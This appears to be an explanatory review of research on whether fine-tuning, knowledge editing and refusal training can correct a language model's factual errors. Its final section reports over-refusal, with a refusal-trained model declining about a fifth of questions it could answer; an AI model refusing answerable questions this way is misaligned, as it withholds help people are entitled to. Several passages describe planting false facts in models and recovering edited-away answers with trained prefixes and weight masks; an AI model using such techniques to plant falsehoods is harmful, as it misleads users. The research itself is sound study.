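# Can fine-tuning correct what a language model has wrong? Evidence from new facts, refusal data, knowledge editing and unlearning

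## What a wrong answer is, and what it would mean to overwrite it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer factual questions using numerical weights set during training on a very large body of text. The model contains no list of facts to edit. If it gives the wrong birthplace for a politician, a developer can either supply the right information with every question or change the weights. Changing the weights usually means fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Whether fine-tuning can replace a wrong answer depends on why the model gives it and on what counts as replacing it.

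### Answers as probabilities

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so the same prompt always yields the same answer. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. A single wrong answer is therefore one output from a distribution of possible answers, and the rest of that distribution may differ greatly between cases.

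Fine-tuning acts on that distribution. For each training example the program computes a loss, $-\log P(a \mid q)$, which is large when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. It then finds the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change of the weights $\theta$ would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step $\eta$ the opposite way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a \mid q)$$

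Training repeats this over many examples. LoRA, a variant that takes less computation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small low-rank addition to them. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so raising the probability of the desired answer lowers the probabilities of the others, including the old wrong answer. But the loss has no term for the old answer, so it can fall equally whether training removes that answer or only makes the new one more probable. The model also uses the changed weights to answer other questions, so those answers may change too.

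### Three sources of error

Take an invented bridge engineer, Ilse Marrant, born in Ghent. Someone asks three models ten times each, with sampling, where she was born.

| Model | Ten sampled answers | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| A | Brussels, Lyon, Antwerp, Brussels, Geneva, Lille, Liège, Brussels, Paris, Rouen | No knowledge |
| B | Brussels six times, Ghent three times, Antwerp once | Latent knowledge |
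| C | Brussels ten times | Held falsehood |

A test that records only each model's most frequent answer gets "Brussels" from all three and counts three identical errors. Model A has no information about Marrant and guesses various cities that suit her name. Model B has latent knowledge, meaning that it can produce the right answer under some prompts or in some samples but usually gives another. Model C has a held falsehood, a wrong answer that it gives consistently.

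Latent knowledge is common, even in strong models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to the missing name. It counted the fact as known only if the model also answered four separate questions about it, two of which ran in the reverse direction (for example, asking which band first played at a club instead of where the band first played). GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet such models failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer without reasoning first. Some of that gap comes from the strict test, which counts a fact as not known if the model misses even one reverse question. But when the strongest reasoning models could reason first, they recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had missed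 and at most a fifth of the facts they had not encoded. That difference is hard to explain if the models had not stored the answers.

Prompting can also correct some errors of this kind, though it rarely helps when the model lacks the answer. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, took questions that three small open models had answered correctly six times out of six and changed the surrounding prompt. The models then got 4–24% of them wrong. Adding an instruction to be factual and precise corrected between 9% and 51% of these errors, depending on the model and the prompt, but only about 1–3% of the errors on questions the models had never answered correctly. When a model can already produce the right answer, fine-tuning only needs to make it do so usually.

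*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest measurement of held falsehoods. It calls an error self-consistent when the greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all mean the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors fell steeply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Larger models evidently fill gaps in their knowledge without correcting their consistent errors. The paper leaves the cause open but suggests misconceptions in the training text or biases from later supervised training. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama3.1-70B to the same consistent errors. This is weak evidence against the misconception explanation, since a falsehood repeated all over the web should have reached both models, although the larger one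 may also have seen more of the corrections.

Some wrong answers persist through rewording as well as resampling. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 finance-exam questions that had been altered without changing their meaning. Where the models were consistent and wrong, they gave the same wrong answer to all three variants in 77.7% of cases. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of a set of hard science questions for every person who ran the test. Because these are exam questions, a steady error may come from faulty reasoning. In the science set, the order of the options also influenced the model's choice, and the answer key seemed to be wrong for a few questions.

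A model that keeps getting a question wrong may also just not know the answer, in a setting that demands one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reworded questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had got wrong. In 62% of cases, some rewording, instruction or sampling setting produced the right answer. In 36%, none did, and no response expressed doubt. That share fell to 4% when the researchers added an instruction that permitted "I don't know". The drop overstates how readily the models' responses express doubt, because a single expression of doubt under any of the tested conditions removed a question from this group. The remaining 4% is still a better place to look for held falsehoods than the 36%, though the researchers did not check whether the wrong answers in either group agreed with one another.

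Ten identical answers do not show where the answer came from, either. Model C may have learned a false statement about Marrant, or it may answer Brussels for anyone with a Belgian-sounding name. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, describe a third possibility, that a true association produces a false answer. Barack Obama's name occurs so often beside Chicago that a model may complete "was born in the city of" with Chicago. To find such cases, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the prompt and measured how much the output distribution changed. On LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 wrong answers depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and 7,381 did not. The model produced the 1,406 through much the same internal steps as correct recall, so a method that finds facts by tracing recall would find these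 errors too. Nobody sampled those questions repeatedly, so we can't tell how many of the 1,406 are held falsehoods. The counts do suggest that ungrounded guesses far outnumber errors of association, at least in a small model asked about many obscure people and places.

### The known and unknown classes

An experimenter must establish which facts are new to a model before studying what those facts do to it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this for PaLM 2-M, a Google model, with questions generated from the Wikidata database. They put each question to the model in ten different prompts, each opening with four randomly chosen examples of the same kind of question with its answer. They took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at temperature 0.5 from every prompt, and sorted the resulting 170 answers per question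 as follows.

| Class | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All right | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Some right | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda; the model also gave Belmopan) |
| Weakly known | None right | At least one right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist; the model also gave film director, actor, musician) |
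| Unknown | None right | None right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County; the model gave Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas) |

About a third of the training questions (27,673 of 81,700) fell into the unknown class. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 non-matching answers by hand and found that 90 were wrong. The others were paraphrases or named a larger or smaller place than the reference did.

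Model B from the invented case counts as weakly known if its greedy answers were all Brussels. Models A and C both count as "unknown". The definition depends only on whether the right answer ever appears, so it groups ignorance with held falsehoods. The scattered Benedict answers suggest ignorance, but the paper does not report how many unknown questions repeatedly got the same wrong answer. Its check on the class does not separate the two either. After fine-tuning, the models still answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly. Gekhman and colleagues read this as a sign that the facts really were missing, but a class full of settled falsehoods would have scored just as badly.

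The main findings are that a model learns unknown facts slowly and then makes more errors on other questions. These findings average over facts the model is ignorant of and facts it has wrong, so they cannot show whether fine-tuning can overwrite a falsehood. If nine in ten of the unknown facts were cases of ignorance, the averages would be nearly the same whether the model learned the remaining tenth immediately or never. This looks easy to fix, because the 170 answers to each question already exist, and a test for agreement like that of Tan and colleagues would separate the two kinds of fact.

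The label "unknown" is also limited, because a model can have the right answer in its weights and never produce it, so "unknown" is best read as "never in the samples taken". In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models, and trained a simple classifier to score candidate answers using the models' internal activations. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries.

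### Facts as keys and values

Methods that target a single fact need some idea of where the model stores it. A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers, which transform each position separately. In one influential account, a weight matrix $W$ in a feed-forward layer works as a lookup table. A key vector $k$ encodes a query such as "The capital of Malaysia is", and multiplying it by $W$ gives a value vector $v$ that steers the output towards Kuala Lumpur. The matrix stores the fact when $Wk \approx v$. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) describes how to edit a fact on this account, by finding the layer most responsible for it and then adjusting $W$ there so that $k$ gives a new value while other keys keep theirs.

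The lookup-table account of how models store facts is contested. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models retrieve facts through redundant pathways, and that later layers partly compensate when an experimenter disables one layer. If a fact is stored in many places, changing one matrix should not erase it, yet such changes do alter the model's answer. An edit may therefore succeed even if the lookup-table account is wrong.

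### Overwriting, masking and the standard measures

Overwriting an old answer means replacing it so that it no longer determines the model's behaviour and cannot easily be recovered. Masking changes the model's answer but leaves the old one recoverable from the weights. If Model C outputs "Ghent" after training, either may have happened, and we can find out which by trying to recover "Brussels".

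Holmov and colleagues tried this on models altered by ROME and MEMIT, two methods for rewriting single facts in the weights. They trained one mask, a pattern of weights to switch off, on thousands of edits, then applied it to edits not used in training. The mask switched off between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer. The edited models almost never preferred the original answer before the mask was applied, but did so for 68–82% of the unseen edits afterward. Because the mask was not trained on those facts, it cannot have added the original answers itself.

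Changing only the model's input can bring back the answer it gave before an edit. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained a short prefix of 16 input vectors to place before a question, and it restored the model's pre-edit answer for 80% of held-out edited facts. A version in ordinary text tokens, which anyone could paste into a chat window, restored it for 49%. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) calls an edit superficial when carefully built prompts bring the original answer back. Interference between facts can leave similar traces. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that after twenty successive rounds of writing facts into a model, original facts that it now answered wrongly were still detectable in the probabilities it assigned.

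These tests can show that a change only masked the old answer, but they can't show that it overwrote the answer, because a better prefix might later succeed where one attempt failed. "Overwritten" is therefore always relative to how hard someone has tried to recover the old answer.

The three usual scores for an edit do not measure whether the old answer has been overwritten or only masked. Papers such as *SetKE* (2025) report all three. Efficacy is success on the edit's own prompt, where the model now answers "Ghent" to the question it was trained on. Generalisation is success on rewordings, such as "Ilse Marrant's native city is". Locality means that other facts stay the same, so other engineers keep their birthplaces. A masked answer can score well on all three. The edited models in the study by Baser and colleagues had efficacy scores of 0.85 to 0.97 before the prefix brought most of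 the old answers back. A high generalisation score also does not show that a belief has changed, since a model may pass on every rewording and still place Marrant's childhood home in Brussels.

### Correcting an error and planting one

Many editing tests replace a fact that the model has right with a false one, which is the reverse of what a developer would care about. The worked example in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* makes Singapore the capital of Malaysia, and Holmov and colleagues use an edit in which Marie Curie discovers krypton. Holmov and colleagues, like Baser and colleagues, drew their edits from CounterFact, a dataset of such counterfactuals. This design is practical because if the model starts to give a false answer that it never gave before, the edit must be responsible. But it is doubtful that the results transfer to correcting errors.

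Planting a falsehood in a model may be harder than correcting an error. A true fact usually has support from many texts and from related facts that the model has also learned, and a planted falsehood conflicts with all of them. A correction may agree with those related facts, and if the right answer was already latent in the model, the correction only has to make the model more likely to give it. If so, the failures of planted edits make correction look less effective than it is.

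Correcting a model's error may still be harder than planting a false fact. The error may rest on a strong association, such as the one between Obama and Chicago, which remains true and useful after the correction and keeps making the old answer more likely. The model may also never have seen the right answer or any related facts that would support it. And success at planting false facts is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning can fix ignorance, where the model has no settled answer to displace.

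The recovery results also run mostly in one direction, since the pre-edit answer that Baser and colleagues bring back is normally the true one. They also report that their technique raised factual recall in unedited models by 53.9% relative to ordinary prompting. The prefixes may therefore work partly by favouring well-supported answers in general, which would help to recover a truth after a false edit but not an error after a correction. To test correction, researchers would need to find an error that the model makes consistently, train in the right answer, and see whether the same tools can bring the error back.

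## Training on question-answer pairs that contain new facts

The most direct way to correct a wrong answer is to train the model on the question and the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues measured how this affects the model's other knowledge, and much later work on the method starts from their experiment. They used their classes, from highly known to unknown, to build training sets of equal size with different numbers of facts that were new to the model.

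### The PaLM 2-M experiment

Each training set held 6,142 question-answer pairs from 12 relations, which are kinds of question such as "Where was X born?" or "Who is X married to?". The researchers trained PaLM 2-M on each set for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point it answered every training question correctly. They also kept the version that scored best on a separate set of questions, usually from between the fifth and tenth epochs. This is called early stopping, and it is a standard way to limit overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on other questions.

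They then tested both versions on 10,481 other questions. No subject or answer in the test set also appeared in training, so the model had to rely on what it had learned before fine-tuning. A falling score therefore meant that the model was getting questions wrong that it could have answered. The model did not know the answers to a third of the test questions, so even the best scores were low.

| Facts in the training set | Test accuracy at early stopping | Test accuracy after 50 epochs |
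|---|---|---|
| Highly known only | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known only | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known only | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Half known, half unknown | 43.0% | 38.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early-stopping point, it had fitted most of the known facts in a mixed set but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Test accuracy fell as it learned the rest over the remaining epochs. Accuracy fell most when the model was trained on unknown facts alone. That model scored 95.6% on highly known test questions at early stopping and 55.8% after 50 epochs.

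A set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, which might itself explain the losses. To check, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the unknown facts from each mixed set and trained on what was left. At early stopping, this made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained without the unknown facts did clearly better than those trained with them, and only slightly worse than they had at early stopping. Long training was harmful mainly when the set contained facts the model didn't know.

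Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were absent from training. It dropped by up to 6 points on seven other relations, such as who founded a company or wrote a book, compared with up to 14 points on the 12 relations in the training set.

Early stopping is an easy remedy for a developer who only wants the model to answer in a certain format. It protects the old answers by ending training before the model has learned most of the new ones. A developer who wants to correct errors has to continue into the later part of training, which teaches the new answers but also damages the old ones.

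### A linear estimate of the damage

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect in a regression, fitted to results from every epoch of every mixture. With $N$ the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ the numbers of each type that the model has fitted so far:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

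For the half-and-half set, the equation gives its highest possible value, 36.9 + 3.65 = 40.6%, when the model has fitted all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. This is below the 43.0% observed at early stopping. Once the model has fitted everything, the equation predicts 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4%, against an observed 38.8%. Both predictions are about 2.4 points too low. The predicted fall of 4.15 points is very close to the observed fall of 4.2, but the match is partly luck, because at early stopping the model had not fitted every known fact and had fitted a few unknown ones.

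For a set made up entirely of unknown facts, the equation instead predicts too high an accuracy after full training, 28.6% compared with the 25.8% the model scored. It also gives all known facts the same weight, although the table shows a gap of almost 8 points between training on maybe known and on weakly known facts for 50 epochs. The regression accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy, so the direction of the effect is secure, but an individual prediction can be off by two or three points, which is more than half the effect it predicts for a mixed set.

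The equation also can't be used to estimate how much harm a small correction would do. Its inputs are shares of a training set of fixed size, so it gives the same result for ten new facts as for ten thousand if they make up the same share of their training sets.

### From one new fact to 3,000

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) varied the number of new facts, using LoRA to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 facts that it had never gotten right. After ten epochs of training, they asked the model all 21,036 questions in their collection, each with ten different prompts, and counted how many had moved up or down between unknown, maybe known and highly known.

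The model learned almost everything. It gave the right answer for at least 98% of the new facts at every size, provided that the training set contained nothing else. The effects on the whole collection were less encouraging:

| New facts taught | Questions that moved up a class | Questions that moved down a class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 24.5% |
| 50 | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 6.7% | 17.2% |
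| 500 | 9.6% | 19.5% |
| 3,000 | 22.2% | 23.5% |

Losses exceeded gains at every size, and the gains are probably overstated because the collection includes the questions the model was trained on. With 3,000 new facts, those questions could account for about 14 points of the 22-point gain.

Training on ten new facts did more harm than training on 3,000. After training on ten, the model gave fewer than half as many distinct answers as before, and it gave one of them, "Alençon", 9,393 times. Small sets apparently taught it to favour a few answers whatever the question. Training also made the model much less cautious. The original model declined to answer 15% of the questions, with phrases such as "I couldn't find any information", but it declined only about 4% after training on one new fact and none after ten. Some of the gains came from correct guesses on questions the model had previously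 declined.

Pletenev and colleagues mixed in facts the model already knew. Adding ten known facts for each of 3,000 new ones reduced the share of questions that moved down from 23.5% to 14.9%. But the model learned only 48% of the new facts in the ten epochs, so part of the improvement may reflect less learning. Adding one known fact per new one gave a better tradeoff, as the model still learned 92% of the new facts and 20.2% of questions moved down.

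A shorter test on Mistral-7B suggests that not all of this movement reflects a change in what the model knows. Training on one new fact and one rewording of it moved 15.9% of questions up and 10.6% down. A single fact can't have taught the model thousands of answers, so the training more likely changed how the model responds to this type of prompt, for instance how readily it gives a definite answer.

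### Why old answers disappear

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, propose that training on little-known facts teaches a model to ignore the subject's name. When a model is asked for someone's occupation, it can use what it has stored about that person or guess a common answer, such as "actor". If it has stored very little about the person, guessing contributes more to producing the training answer, so training strengthens the model's tendency to guess.

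They prove this for a simplified transformer with a single attention layer. In that model, the score of a candidate answer is a weighted average:

$$\text{score}(a) = \alpha \cdot S(a, \text{name}) + (1-\alpha) \cdot S(a, \text{question type})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the subject's name, and $S$ measures how strongly the weights link the name, or the question type, to an answer. The strength of the link from the name to the correct answer is the fact's salience, which grows with the number of times the model saw the fact during its original training.

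To see what happens when $\alpha$ falls, suppose, with invented numbers, that a botanist's name gives "botanist" a score of 4 and "actor" 0, while the question type gives "botanist" 1 and "actor" 3. With attention divided evenly between the name and the question type, "botanist" outscores "actor" by 2.5 to 1.5. If only a fifth of the attention goes to the name, "actor" scores higher, by 2.4 to 1.6. With that same split, the model still answers correctly for a famous botanist whose name gives "botanist" a score of 12, because "botanist" then outscores "actor" by 3.2 to 2.4.

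Each training step moves attention towards whichever part of the prompt did more to support the correct answer. When the question is about an obscure actor's occupation, that part is the question type rather than the name. All occupation questions share this type, so the step reduces attention to the name in all of them. The links stored for each name don't change, so in this account the lost answers are only masked.

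The experiments on real models fit the theory reasonably well. Ghosal and colleagues took questions that shared a relation and an answer (all the actors, for instance), divided them into better-known and lesser-known halves, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on one half or the other. On test questions with different answers, accuracy was 44.5% after training on the better-known half and 37.4% after training on the lesser-known half. The second model also showed less attention to the subjects' names. The two models did about equally well on the most popular test subjects, but the first did better on less popular ones, as the theory predicts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also found reduced attention to the key names in a question after training on new facts.

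A second explanation is that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the PaLM experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. As the smallest Qwen model learned 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Accuracy stayed level when the training set contained only known facts.

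They then taught the model invented places and their countries. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sorts completely. With a million new facts, its score on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names were realistic and by at most 4 when they were codes. With 10,000 facts, the drop grew as the names became more like those of real cities: 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for mixtures, and 10.3 for realistic names.

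The lookup-table account of storage gives a simple reason. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece writes a link between the key for Bergadena and the output for Greece. When the model later looks up Milan, the new link adds to the score for Greece in proportion to the overlap between the two keys:

$$\text{added score for Greece} \;\propto\; \eta \,\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}} \rangle$$

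where $\eta$ is the size of the training step. If enough such additions accumulate, "Greece" overtakes "Italy". A random code has a key unlike that of any city, so its link does little harm.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained the attention layers alone, leaving the feed-forward layers fixed. If changes to attention caused most of the damage, this model should have lost much of its accuracy on known facts, but it kept 93% accuracy on the highly known ones and learned almost none of the new ones. Training the feed-forward layers alone reproduced the full loss. These results count against Ghosal's account, which locates the damage in attention weights, although changes in the feed-forward layers can also redirect attention in later layers. The test is also limited because every known fact in it was highly known, and Ghosal and colleagues predict that losing attention does little harm to recall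 of such facts. A fair comparison would repeat the test on maybe known and weakly known facts. Until then, interference is the better explanation for the loss of well-known facts, and lost attention may still explain much of the loss among obscure ones.

Kaplan and colleagues found a way to avoid most of the damage. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy, and then continued training with an added penalty whenever the model's output probabilities moved away from those of the copy. This method, called self-distillation, cut the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to about 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Penalizing changes to the weights themselves helped much less. Self-distillation also worked on ordinary instruction data. On 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, held-out factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak under standard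 training and 1.7 points with self-distillation. Teaching new facts therefore need not do as much damage as it did in the 2024 experiments, at least in small models.

### Rewording and reversal

A model that answers its training question correctly may have learned the fact or only a response to that exact wording. Gekhman and colleagues counted a training fact as fitted when the model correctly answered the training question itself. Pletenev and colleagues changed the examples placed before the question but kept the question's wording. They used reworded questions as extra training data, which helped the model learn faster when it was trained on 3,000 new facts.

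In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can recall new facts when the wording or the order changes. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, with 30 rewordings of each statement. When the statements put the description before the name, as in "The director of [film title] is Daphne Barrington", the model gave the right name for about 97% of new rewordings in the same order. When given the name and asked for the description, it was almost never right. The pattern also appears in facts that models learned before any fine-tuning. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

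This failure is unsurprising given the loss function. Training on "What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda" raises the probability of "Punta Gorda" after "Toledo District", but it doesn't train the model to produce "Toledo District" after "Punta Gorda". On the lookup-table account, training links the district's key to the town's name, and a question that starts from the town uses a different key.

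Later work shows that the failure depends on the training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024) added copies of the training text with the word order reversed but names left intact, and models then answered reversed questions much better. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, 2025) found that models handle reversals well when the statements are in the prompt. Fine-tuned models also improved when the training set included inferences like these, written out by a model. Fine-tuning thus seems to correct roughly the forms of the fact that the training examples cover, which is one reason to train on many varied documents instead of a single question.

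### Training only on what the model can recall

If unfamiliar facts cause the trouble, a developer can remove them from the training data. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tried this on 3,468 prompts with human-written answers, using Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. In their main method, Recall Rewrite, a helper model splits each answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each claim. The model to be trained answers each question twice. A claim stays if answers to at least two of its questions support it and answers to at most two contradict it. The helper model then rewrites the training answer without the rejected claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. For Qwen, 79% of the factual claims remained.

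They tested the results by asking for biographies of 500 people and checking every claim against Wikipedia. In another experiment, they kept the prompts and the number of refusals in the training set the same, and varied only the share of the training set's factual claims that the model could recall.

| Training answers for Qwen 3 4B | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
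| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Low-probability claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| Controlled: all claims known | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| Controlled: half known | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| Controlled: none known | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Recall Rewrite has the highest share of supported claims, but it achieves much of this by refusing half the requests, and the number of correct claims also drops by half. Becker and colleagues found that the refusals almost always concerned people the standard model had made things up about, so refusing is useful here, but it isn't better recall.

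An older, simpler filter, which removes claims the model assigned a low probability, gives cleaner evidence. The model trained on the remaining text hardly ever refused, and it made almost as many correct claims as the standard model but about a third fewer false ones. Removing unfamiliar material from the training data can therefore reduce fabrication without making the model less informative.

The controlled experiment supports the same conclusion, but the improvement was uneven. Gekhman's regression would predict steady improvement as the share of known claims in training rises. In this experiment, having half the claims known was no better than having none, and nearly all the benefit came from removing the remaining unknown claims. A second test on a broader range of subjects showed the same pattern, with 79.0% of the model's claims supported when no training claims were known, 78.7%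 when half were and 84.7% when all were. The number of refusals in training was constant, so perhaps even a moderate number of unknown claims cancels the effect of those refusals. Training on "I don't know" in place of unknown answers uses that effect more deliberately.

All these filters delete the claims that would correct a model's consistent errors, because the model can't recall a claim that contradicts a falsehood it has learned. Training on the remaining data may still make the model less inclined to invent things.

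### Corrections that contradict a settled answer

Like the PaLM study, the later experiments did not separate facts the model had wrong from facts it did not know. The distinction could change the results, for example with self-distillation. Its penalty keeps the model close to the output probabilities of the frozen copy, including on the questions it is being taught. If the copy does not know an answer, it spreads its probability over many guesses, and the penalty does little to prevent the model from learning any one answer. But if the copy gives "Brussels" nearly all the probability, the penalty directly discourages the model from learning "Ghent". The method that best protects old knowledge may therefore also protect old errors, and Kaplan and colleagues' averages would not show this.

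Some of the data needed to check this are available. Becker and colleagues have published the ten sampled answers for every claim, so a researcher could select the claims whose wrong answers agree and train on those separately.

The closest experiment, reported in *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), did the reverse of correction. It trained Qwen3.6-27B to give false answers to questions on which the model had clearly favoured the true answer. The fine-tuned models stated the false answers when they replied in their own words, but still gave the true answer a higher probability when offered a choice between the two. This looks like masking, where training hides the old answer without replacing it. However, the training contained no multiple-choice questions, so the new answer may have failed to carry over to that format.

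In a second test, the researchers trained each model on a false outcome of one of 12 recent events. They then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations and scores statements as true or false, to compare the true outcome with the false one. All the models asserted the false outcome, but the probe's scores differed widely. Models whose scores favoured the true outcome more strongly also tended to give more harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions (correlation 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). When the training text described a world in which the false outcome had happened, the scores usually shifted further towards the false outcome, and harmful answers became rarer for 11 of the 12 events.

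Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a true update could have the same side effect if it contradicts what the model has stored. This is possible, but they tested only falsehoods. Their models had learned the true outcomes from ordinary text, along with related facts, while a model's own error may have far fewer related facts supporting it. The training answers also came from a model instructed to assert something false, and may show signs of that pretence. The safest finding to apply to correction is the narrower one that two models can give the same new answer equally consistently while their internal activations rank the old answer very differently.

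## How refusal data changes answers it does not teach

A developer can also train a model to answer "I don't know" to the questions it gets wrong. These training examples are called refusal data. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, argue that a model's knowledge shifts during fine-tuning, and that it can then answer some questions it used to get wrong. If so, refusal data might correct errors even though it contains no new facts.

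### Building the data

A developer has to test a model on questions before deciding which ones it should refuse. In *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), the model answers each training question once, and a program compares its answer with the answer key. In the main version, every training example contains the true answer, followed by a question about whether the model is sure. The target response is "I am sure" if the model's own answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. This version does teach new facts, each with an expression of doubt attached. A second version replaces the true answer to each missed question with one of 16 phrases such as "It is not known", so the model never sees the fact. A third version keeps the true answers but tests the model ten times on each question and attaches "I am unsure" to the half of the questions with the most varied answers.

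Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sampled ten answers from Llama-2-7b-chat to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. In their main experiments, a question counted as known only if all ten answers were right. They then trained the model to give one of its own correct answers to each known question and a fixed refusal sentence to every other question.

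These choices matter for the three invented models from the first section, which all usually give Ilse Marrant's birthplace as Brussels instead of Ghent.

| Method | A: scattered guesses | B: Ghent in three samples of ten | C: Brussels every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, main version | "Ghent", unsure | "Ghent", unsure unless its one answer was Ghent | "Ghent", unsure |
| Zhang, replacement | Refusal | Refusal unless its one answer was Ghent | Refusal |
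| Zhang, by agreement | "Ghent", unsure | "Ghent", sure or unsure depending on the other questions | "Ghent", sure |
| Cheng | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |

Model C consistently gives the same wrong answer, and only the agreement version trains it to give the right one with confidence. This is an unintended result of using consistency as a sign of knowledge. Cheng's method trains all three models to refuse the question, even though Model B sometimes answers it correctly.

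### Over-refusal

Refusal training teaches models to refuse, even on questions far from the training data. After training on TriviaQA, the model that Cheng and colleagues used refused 98% of questions about artificial entities, which no model could know anything about. But it also refused many questions it could have answered, which is called over-refusal. The results on 11,313 test questions were as follows.

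| Outcome after refusal training | Share of test questions |
|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 28.57% |
| Refused, and labelled unknown beforehand | 46.19% |
| Refused, but labelled known beforehand | 19.24% |
| Answered wrongly | 6.00% |

Before training, the model answered 45.05% of the questions correctly in all ten attempts, and after training it refused more than two-fifths of those. Zhu and colleagues cite this result as a drop in accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57%, but the first figure leaves out every question the model answered correctly only some of the time. In their own test of the same model on the same questions, it got 54.0% right before training. The real loss of correct answers was therefore probably larger than the one they cite.

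The table also gives a lower limit on how many "unknown" questions the trained model got right. The "known" questions that it answered made up 25.81% of the test set (45.05% minus 19.24%). Since it answered 28.57% of the test set correctly, at least 2.76% of the test set, about 310 questions, was labelled "unknown" but answered correctly. These aren't necessarily corrections, because a question that the model had answered correctly nine times out of ten also counted as "unknown".

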